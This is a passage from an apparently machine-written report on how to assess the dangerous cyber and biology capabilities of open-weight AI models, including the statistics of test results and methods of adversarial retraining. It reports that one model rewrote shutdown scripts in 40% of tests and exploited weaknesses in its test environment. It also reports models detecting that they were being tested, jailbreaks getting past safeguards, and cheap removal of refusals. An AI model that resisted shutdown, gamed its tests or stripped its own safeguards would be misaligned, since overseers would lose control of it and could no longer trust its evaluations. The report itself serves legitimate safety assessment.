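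Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.AI, published a similar pair of findings about the next model in the series. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits without human help. They also found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. As a competitor, Anthropic has an obvious interest in the second finding. The first is much more important for rating the weights, and would be just as important if GLM-5.3 had refused every request.

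### Combining the measurements

Separate results make it hard for a buyer to tell which of two models is more dangerous, so raters are tempted to combine them, but an average can hide a very low score. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* gives GLM-5 a composite of 63 out of 100, or "Fair". Its sub-scores include 73 for human rights, 96 for resisting political harms, 82 for resisting authoritarian uses and 0 for resisting historical revisionism. A plain average of those four is 63, the same as for a model that scored 63 on each. None of the four measures whether GLM-5 could help somebody build a weapon.

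Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, propose a profile that reports each part separately. They define dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an attacker who has only black-box access, so their definition includes how well the model refuses, which this report counts as a safeguard. They tested twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology in three ways.

The first test measures knowledge, with 3,773 multiple-choice questions. The chance that a model with ability $\theta$ correctly answers a question of difficulty $b$ is

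$$P = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A model with no relevant knowledge gets a quarter of the questions right by chance, and a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering it correctly. The model's knowledge score, $K$, is the ability $\theta$ that best fits all its answers.

The researchers measure defence, $D$, in 298 scenarios. In each, another AI model plays an attacker who pushes harder over five rounds, and an AI judge scores how well the tested model resists. To measure harm, the researchers ask the tested model 200 open questions and record $RR$, the share that get no usable answer, and $H_{\text{cond}}$, the average severity, out of 100, of the answers it does give. The published profile is $\langle K, D, (RR, H_{\text{cond}}) \rangle$.

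Rating hazard knowledge separately from refusals is useful because two models can have similar knowledge but get very different scores for refusals. On the 304 questions most specific to hazards, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 scored too close to tell apart, but their defence scores were about 73 and 96, respectively. In one scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused the opening request in 20 characters but had supplied a complete protocol by the fifth round.

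Jin and colleagues keep the entries separate because their units differ, though anyone can rescale numbers to a common unit. A stronger reason is that adding the entries would let a strong defence make up for a lot of dangerous knowledge, even though an attacker who holds the weights can remove the defence and keep the knowledge. Without a total, the profile ranks two models only if one is worse on every entry. Otherwise the buyer has to decide which entry matters most.

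They do allow one combination, which they call expected harm:

$$EH = (1 - RR) \times H_{\text{cond}}.$$

Expected harm is correctly calculated as the average severity over all the questions, with unanswered ones counted as zero, but it may not track how dangerous a model is. If one model answers 90% of questions at a severity of 20, and another answers 10% at a severity of 90, their expected harms are 18 and 9, so the first looks twice as bad. But an attacker would probably prefer the second, because they can ignore the useless answers and keep asking.

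The severity score has a similar weakness. An answer can earn up to 25 points for each of four qualities: completeness, ease of carrying out, availability of materials and novelty. An answer that nobody could carry out would still score 75 if it got full marks for the other three. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the product is a true expectation only if the points rise in proportion to severity and the four qualities deserve equal weight, but they give no evidence that either condition holds.

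$H_{\text{cond}}$ covers only the questions that a model answered. If it refused the most dangerous ones, nobody knows how severe its answers would have been, and an attacker who removes the refusals from an open-weight model would get those answers. Setting $RR$ to zero in the formula doesn't add them to the score. The rule reasonably summarizes what an online service provides, but it isn't justified as a rating of downloadable weights.

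The knowledge score is also an imperfect measure of capability, because it counts an empty reply, or one that picks no option, as a wrong answer. A model that refuses a question therefore looks as if it doesn't know the answer. The defence test gives an empty reply nearly full marks, even when the service's filter caused it, and for one model up to 78.6% of turns came back empty. The judge also scored 23.8 points higher than three human experts on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank models. The scores can't provide the absolute threshold that a certificate needs.

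### Why a derivative does not inherit a safeguard score

As the previous section explained, a certificate with an attack budget can cover lightly retrained derivatives because the assessor has already allowed for some retraining. A refusal score does not account for retraining. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, points out that refusal tests evaluate the version the developer released, which an attacker can fine-tune into a different one.

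A downloaded model comes without the developer's filters. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that it also comes without the developer's monitoring or bans on users. Refusals learned in training are part of the weights, but they can weaken when someone retrains the model for a harmless purpose.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on Alpaca, a common dataset of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. The model complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests before the training and about 16% afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through the company's service, also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. A likely explanation is that nearly every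 example in such a dataset trains the model to do what the user asks, and none trains it to refuse.

Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals more when the new data closely resembled the data from its original safety training. Since developers of open-weight models seldom publish their safety-training data, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its letters usually can't predict how much the refusals will weaken.

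A $10 adapter can therefore make a refusal score out of date, even if the adapter's maker meant no harm. The maker can rerun the refusal tests on the derivative, which costs little compared with a capability test, but has to know that this is necessary. A good result would still apply only to use by people who don't change the weights. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, attaches this caveat to its own results for GLM-5.2.

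### Questions to ask of a rating

Anyone who wants to rely on a published score can start with these questions.

- **What would a model that knew nothing and refused nothing score?** If it would do badly, as Wren did, the rating measures safeguards.
- **Which file did the rater test, and where?** A result from the developer's website may include filters that a download lacks, and a result for the original release says little about how a derivative refuses.
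- **What could the attacker do?** The rater should state the number of attempts, the money and skill assumed, and whether anyone retrained the model.
- **How did the rater count refusals and empty replies?** In a capability test they should count as missing evidence, because treating them as failures makes a cautious model look incapable.
- **What are the separate results behind the total?** A buyer who sees only a 63 can't tell that one part of it was a zero.
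- **Could the developer have trained on the questions?** Private questions reduce this risk, but then somebody outside the rating company should have checked them.
- **Who chose the harms, and what do they sell?** A rater with its own security product may still be accurate, but its results deserve a second source.
- **When did the test take place?** A jailbreak published since then could have made a refusal score much too generous, even for the same file.

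## Testing the model as released

The simplest capability test uses a model as its developer offers it, with no retraining. The UK and US governments tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3 this way in July 2026, and Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model this way in five risk areas in November. Both assessments are careful, and their results are useful practice material for anyone who has to use test results to state what a model can't do.

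### Kimi K3's cyber test

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK and US governments' testing centres released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which is based mainly on two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen flags mark how far it gets. The early ones include crashing the program, and the most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The main score is the share of all flags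 the model captures.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through a 32-step attack, using at most 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

The agencies compared Kimi K3 with the most capable US models. The Decoder gives the average ExploitBench score of those models as 76.2%.

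| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flags captured | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model of June 2026. GLM-5.2 captured 24% of the flags and reached step 11 on average.

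Despite the zero in the table, Kimi K3 captured about five of the 16 flags on an average task, so it often got partway to a working exploit. A specialist might be able to finish a partial exploit, though a novice could do little with one. An assessor who certifies a model against skilled attackers should therefore think hard before counting everything short of arbitrary code execution as a failure.

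The attempts also varied widely around the average of 17 steps. One completed the attack by reaching step 32, so the other nine must have averaged about 15. From that one success, the agencies conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They are right to, because completing the attack even once shows that the model is capable of it.

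### Setup differences and stated limits

The agencies switched off the outside filters on the US models to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either test, so refusals probably don't explain its lower scores.

Access to the model is a bigger problem. The agencies say they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability comes from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and reported that it had used the version stored at eight bits per weight. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when the agencies tested it, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot released them after the assessment. Applying the results to the released model therefore requires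 assuming that it behaves like the one the agencies tested. AISI said in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it would test Kimi K3 again once the weights were out.

The agencies also list ways The Last Ones is easier than a real network. Nobody defends it, it has no defensive software, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Its builders also made sure a path to the end exists. A model that completes it might still fail against a well-run bank's network.

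Other features of such tests can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI says its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro probably underestimated both slightly, because it did not tune its setup to maximise their performance. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems with a prompt from Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also rose from 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July to 24.4% in the joint assessment two weeks later, and the agencies don't explain why. A difference of three points could decide whether a model passes a certificate's threshold, though it hardly affects a comparison with the leaders, which score 76%.

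### What zero successes in 41 trials can rule out

Suppose a model has the same chance $p$ of success on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it fails all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with total failure, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

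For 41 trials, $p_{\max}$ is about 7%. If Kimi K3's true success rate were higher than that, zero successes would occur less than 5% of the time. A true rate of 5% or 6% is still consistent with the result. So the result shows that Kimi K3 is far behind models that succeed on about half the tasks, but not that it can never succeed.

The bound is approximately $3/n$, which gives 7.3% for 41 trials. Halving the bound therefore takes twice as many trials.

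An assessor who reports "0 of 41" can't rule out a 7% success rate, at which at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 52% of the time.

Repeated attempts are often not independent, because a model that doesn't understand a technique will probably keep failing. Testers can repeat each task to check whether a failure was instead an unlucky guess, in which case the model may succeed next time. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites results from Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. The total matches ten attempts at each of the 41 vulnerabilities.

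Those 410 attempts provide less evidence than attempts at 410 separate tasks would. If a model had failed all of them, the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.7% on its success rate, but only for those 41 vulnerabilities. An assessor predicting how the model would do on a new vulnerability would still have only 41 examples to go on. Testing more vulnerabilities would improve that prediction more than repeating the same ones.

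A score that counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once has to be reported with the number of attempts. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. If the model had one attempt at each scenario, its success rate was 23%. If it had ten, a success rate of only 2.6% per attempt would be enough to expect three completed scenarios.

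### What one success in ten can tell

Kimi K3's single complete attack in ten attempts proves that it can complete The Last Ones, but leaves its success rate very uncertain. The usual exact 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. The lower limit is the rate at which one or more successes would come up only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which one or none would:

$$1-(1-p_{\text{low}})^{10} = 0.025$$

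$$(1-p_{\text{high}})^{10} + 10\,p_{\text{high}}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{9} = 0.025$$

The solutions are about 0.3% and 45%. Kimi K3 may complete the attack almost every other time, or it may have been very lucky.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten attempts. Two successes against one is too little evidence to conclude that GPT-5.5 is better at this. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had three successes between them, the first would get at least two of those successes half the time. Seven against one would be much stronger evidence, because equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, only about 2% of the time.

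The average number of steps completed is often more useful for comparisons, since even a failed attempt adds information. But the steps must be done in order, so ten attempts can all stall at the same obstacle. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks cyber skill or because it has trouble keeping a long plan going. The difference matters for a rating because a human helper or better surrounding software might solve the planning problem without changing the weights.

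AISI estimates that one full attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. If Kimi K3 cost the same, ten attempts would cost $460. If its success rate were at the bottom of the interval, an attacker would need about 400 attempts on average. Those would cost roughly $18,000, close to the monthly budget assumed earlier for a skilled developer. But in a real network, hundreds of failed attempts would give defenders many chances to notice the attack.

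### Why the tasks are not a random sample of attacks

These calculations treat the tasks as random draws from a larger pool. In the invented Heron-27B example, the assessor drew 60 practice networks from a pool, so the upper limit applied to the whole pool. ExploitBench has no such pool, since its 41 tasks all come from one piece of software and someone had already found and patched every vulnerability.

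Real attackers choose their targets. Browser makers put great effort into security, so a criminal who can't break into V8 may look for an office router that nobody has updated in years. Kimi K3 could help attack that router even if it failed every browser task. But ExploitBench also makes the task easier by giving the model the vulnerability and the patch, while a real attacker may first have to find a vulnerability. Nobody can tell, then, whether the 7% overstates or understates the model's success outside the test.

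The tasks also resemble each other. If success in V8 depends on one technique that the model handles badly, the model may fail all 41 tasks for the same reason, and a little training on that technique could raise its score on many of them. The formula treats the 41 failures as independent, but if they share a cause, they are weaker evidence about other software than 41 independent failures would be.

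Leaked solutions, the usual worry with public benchmarks, matter less when a model scores zero, because a model that fails even with such help probably finds the tasks difficult. The best remedy for most of these problems is to define the pool of tasks first, for instance as all the practice networks that a generator can build to a stated design, and then draw tasks from it at random. The assessor would still have to argue that the design resembles the attacks people worry about, and no interval can include the uncertainty in that argument.

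### Item response scoring

CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, to put models that have taken different sets of tests on one scale. Like the knowledge score in *FUSE*, the method estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

If a model has a score of $S$ and a task has a difficulty of $D$ on the same scale, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D-S)/400}}.$$

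When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Every 400 points multiply the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten, but the chance itself rises less than tenfold. If a model has a 50% chance at some task, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. If the weaker model has a 1% chance, the stronger one has about 9%.

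CAISI (2026) used this method in its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the version released in April. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, too close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's score to tell which model is better.

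CAISI then drew a trend line through the scores of the leading US models and found that it passed DeepSeek's score about eight months before DeepSeek's release, around when OpenAI released GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap looked like two months.

Much of the difference seems to come from the tests. On one public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, and both were almost perfect on several mathematics contests. A test can't separate good models when they all get nearly full marks. On PortBench, a programming benchmark that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

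The eight-month figure is for general capability. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and none of these tested whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek's only cyber score, 32%, was partly an estimate, because CAISI ran a subset of the tasks and used the item response model to estimate its results on the rest.

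Even within cyber, estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with the tasks. AISI found that on short cyber tasks DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a model released seven months earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Defenders can use these estimates to judge how much time they have left to prepare, but the estimates only compare models with each other, so they don't help certify that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

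An assessor may also be tempted to use the formula to claim more than the tests support. It takes a second to calculate that a model with a score of 800 should succeed at a task of difficulty 1,600 about 1% of the time, but checking this would take hundreds of trials. The prediction depends on the assumption that one number describes a model's ability at every kind of task. That assumption works fairly well for general-purpose models, which tend to improve at many things together. It is much less safe for a derivative trained only on exploits, which could be mediocre at mathematics and excellent at breaking into browsers. An assessor should therefore never fill in a derivative's missing cyber results from its other scores.

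### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released a new version of the model, V4 Pro 0813, in August and paid Concordia AI to assess it. Concordia published its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) in November. Concordia says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and that the two agreed beforehand on a payment that did not depend on the result. Concordia compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 is made by Z.AI, with which Concordia had written its framework for open-weight models.

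The assessment covers cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In all five, Concordia found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open-weight models. Several of the detailed findings are less reassuring:

- In cyber attacks, the model can help people find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
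- In biology, it beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may make certain tasks easier for people who lack the knowledge, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed.
- In chemistry, it knows a lot, but other models did better at advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds.
- Its attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than its predecessor's.
- It showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

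The finding about complete cyber attacks comes closest to a certificate that a capability is absent. To rely on it, a buyer would need to know how many attacks Concordia had the model attempt, on what targets and with what tools. Concordia's summary gives none of this information. If the model failed in all of 20 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate would be about 14% at 95% confidence. With 299 failures and no successes, the bound would be 1%, but Concordia could report both results in the same words.

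Concordia tested the model with and without guardrails, which are protections added around it. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The scores without guardrails are more relevant to someone who downloads the model. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports an improvement over the April version, along with Concordia's warning that the improvement depends on safeguards that skilled attackers can get around.

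Concordia also read the logs of its tests, which more assessors should do. It looked for refusals in capability tasks and for shortcuts, which make a model look more capable than it is. It found few exact shortcuts, but the model tended to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

The logs also contained frequent signs that the model had detected that it was being tested, especially in two misbehaviour benchmarks, one on resisting shutdown. Concordia therefore advises caution with those results. The 40% rate of rewriting shutdown scripts without guardrails may partly reflect how the model behaves when it detects a test.

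Concordia bases all its conclusions on black-box access through an online service. Its listed methods include benchmarks, prompting attacks, and checks for leaked questions, but not fine-tuning. Before using the assessment as evidence about retrained copies, readers should check the full report for a fine-tuning test. If there is none, they should assume that Concordia did not modify the weights.

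### What a reader can say about each model

After the Kimi K3 assessment, a hosting site could accurately say that the version tested in July 2026 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and did not build a complete exploit for any of the 41 known browser vulnerabilities tested. It could add that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models on both tests. The results would not support a claim that Kimi K3 cannot build browser exploits, or that an attacker would succeed less than 7% of the time.

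A buyer could write that an outside assessor, paid by DeepSeek, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 through an online service and found it less capable than the best available models in five areas of risk. That relative result might well put the model in the lowest tier of DeepSeek's release policy, but it doesn't show that the model is harmless, particularly in cyber attacks and biology, where Concordia itself saw the main concerns about misuse.

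Neither assessment reports any retraining, so the attack budget for changing the weights is zero, and even a derivative made with a $10 adapter exceeds it. The success on The Last Ones is more durable than the failures on ExploitBench, because even if a derivative loses the ability to complete the attack, anyone who wants that ability can still download the original.

Recent releases suggest how much further training can add. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to additional training. In the results that Vonk relays, GLM-5.2 scored zero on a second exploit test with 100 tasks, while GLM-5.3 scored 4%. If each model had one attempt per task, the upper bound for GLM-5.2 would have been about 3%, below GLM-5.3's score. The difference could still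 be luck, since if the models were equally good, all four successes would go to GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a successor to Kimi K3, further trained on what appears to be the same base, and reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's June model on three new and better-protected practice networks. A hosting site that had applied the July results for Kimi K3 to this model would have badly underestimated its capabilities.

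Z.ai and Moonshot have far more money, data and computing power than the skilled developer with one server and $17,000. Their successor models show that the same base can support much stronger cyber skills, but not that an outsider could add those skills cheaply. An assessor has to retrain the model on an outsider's budget to find out what an outsider could do.

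## Retraining the model to find what it can be made to do

OpenAI's 2025 study of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, is probably the most detailed published example of adversarial fine-tuning. It also shows how hard it is to certify a model based on such a test.

### Removing refusals and raising capability

An attacker can retrain a model to stop refusing requests, which gives access to abilities it already has. Further training in a subject such as biology or hacking can also make the model more capable in that subject. An assessor should do these two kinds of retraining separately and test the model after each, because they take very different resources.

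Suppose a model completes 2% of a set of cyber tasks as released, 40% after its refusals are removed, and 45% after further training on hacking exercises. Nearly all the dangerous capability was already in the released weights, and an attacker could easily get it by removing the refusals. If the scores were instead 2%, 4% and 45%, then to get most of that capability an attacker would need the data and skill for the further training. The assessor might then certify the model against people who can only remove refusals, but not against a professional team. A reader who saw only the 45% score couldn't tell these cases apart.

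### How much refusals can hide

FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, has published software for the refusal step. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, use it to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability", which they define as

$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}.$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model helps with. The safety gap is $E$ with the safeguards removed minus $E$ as released.

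In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for one with 405 billion. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while versions with their refusals removed complied with up to 95%. If removing refusals raised compliance from 5% to 95% at every size, the gap between the two versions would be 0.9 times the accuracy, or about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. The measured gaps also widened with size in both Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, though they depend on how completely each method removed the refusals.

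Raw accuracy understates this growth, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of the answers right. With a correction for guessing, the smallest model knew about 40% of the answers and the largest about 80%.

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so these tests give little evidence of how far further training could raise a capability. As with the *FUSE* profile, an assessor of downloadable weights would do better to report accuracy separately.

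Some methods of removing refusals can also damage the model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage to larger models. Editing the weights without training left quality almost unchanged. The multiple-choice scores didn't clearly show the damage, so an assessor who looked only at them could mistake a damaged model for a harmless one.

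Refusals are still cheap to remove from models newer than Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a 2026 open-weight model from Moonshot, in which testers cut refusals from 100% to 5% in about ten hours for less than $500. That is about 3% of the $17,000 budget assumed earlier for a skilled developer. Certifiers who allow for any realistic attack budget should therefore assume that an attacker has removed the model's refusals.

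Assessors who want to compare their results can use a common set of attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) provides one that covers harmful and harmless fine-tuning, and it measures both refusal and general ability. An assessor would still have to add tests for the dangerous capability in question.

### Tampering attacks as a measurement

Prompts are a poor way to search for a hidden capability. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so testers can try only a tiny fraction. They propose also testing with tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or the signals passing through its network. The idea comes from safety margins in engineering, where builders design a structure to carry several times the load they expect.

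To compare the two approaches, the researchers needed models that they knew had a hidden capability. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights in eight ways to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology, and saved eight versions during each training run. Adding one model published by another team gave them 65. They tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering on each model.

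The original Llama model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After the most successful suppression method, it answered 26%, about what it would get by guessing. The best prompt attack raised this to only 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An assessor who relied on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

Tampering also helped to predict attacks that the testers had not seen. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Researchers from AISI also ran a prompt attack that they had kept secret from the colleagues who built the defences, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a good cautious estimate of what unknown prompt attacks can extract, but the estimate can still be too low, as it was for five models.

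An assessor can't run every attack but may not need to. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, so an assessor can learn a lot about a model's resistance to the rest by testing a few. When Che and colleagues predicted how well the worst prompt attack would work from the results of four other attacks, the correlation was 0.77 if all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 if the four could include tampering. The most predictive sets usually mixed different kinds of attack. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore run a few dissimilar attacks rather than many variants of one.

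All 65 models came from the same base model, and many were successive versions from a single training run, so this evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples, so they mostly brought back knowledge that Llama 3 already had. They don't show how well a larger effort could teach a model something new.

### When the result is an upper bound

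In the testable claim set out earlier, the assessor has to show that the best score any attacker could reach within the budget stays below a threshold. Call that best score $M$, and let $s$ be the best score the assessor reaches by retraining. If the assessor keeps to the same budget, tools and data, their attack is one of those that $M$ already covers. Apart from luck in which tasks came up,

$$s \le M.$$

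The result is therefore still a lower bound. To use it as an estimated upper bound, the assessor has to argue that $M$ is at most $s$ plus some small margin. The argument holds only if all of these are true:

- The assessor had at least as much money, data and skill as the assumed attacker.
- They tried several different methods, and further effort had stopped raising the score.
- The tests would have detected the capability if the model had it.
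- The claim covers only attack methods that were public on the stated date.

If any of them is missing, the assessor can report what the model reached but not that others will get no further.

The most direct way to support the argument is to outspend the attacker. If a million dollars' worth of retraining gets a model to 6%, an attacker with $17,000 will probably not reach 10%, though a better method can achieve more with less money.

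This also explains why fine-tuning worked well as a cautious estimate for Che and colleagues. They used access to the weights to predict what people without that access could do. An assessor of an open-weight model has no such advantage, because the attacker can change the weights too.

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI describes its biology tests as designed to probe the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but warns that its scores on hacking challenges "likely represent lower bounds". OpenAI was trying to measure the most the model can do, but it can safely conclude only that the model can do at least as much as the tests showed.

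### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 117 billion weights, in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cyber attacks (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Such an attacker could train the model much further but would lack the expertise and computing power to build a comparable one from scratch.

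A seven-figure budget could be anywhere from $1 million to almost $10 million. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6.3 million at the three dollars an hour assumed earlier. An attacker with $1 million could afford about a sixth of that, while one with $9 million could pay for the chips for the whole run, so only a lack of expertise would stop them. The assumption therefore makes most sense near the bottom of the range, which is still about 60 times the skilled developer's budget.

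OpenAI retrained the model with its best in-house reinforcement learning methods, which few attackers could match. This supports treating the result as an estimated upper bound. However, the researchers tested a near-final version of the model, not the file that OpenAI published. They say the two had similar capabilities, which is probably true, but a certificate for an exact file would need a repeat test on that file or at least some evidence of the similarity.

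The question was whether fine-tuning could bring the model to "High" capability, a level in the company's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

### What retraining added in biology

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general science scores. They then taught it to use a web browser while it worked and trained it on specialist biology material, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Early versions had trailed human experts the most at that skill.

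They used four benchmarks. One tests tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by working in a field. Another has long-form questions about biological threats. The other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, test whether the model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses 52 that scientists wrote up from their own work and that are not online.

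Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a summary of the study, gives the following scores in per cent, which are best treated as approximate. The expert figures come from the model card and the study.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
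| Browser added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3, no refusals, with browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 63 (80th percentile) | about 20 | 42 (median) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

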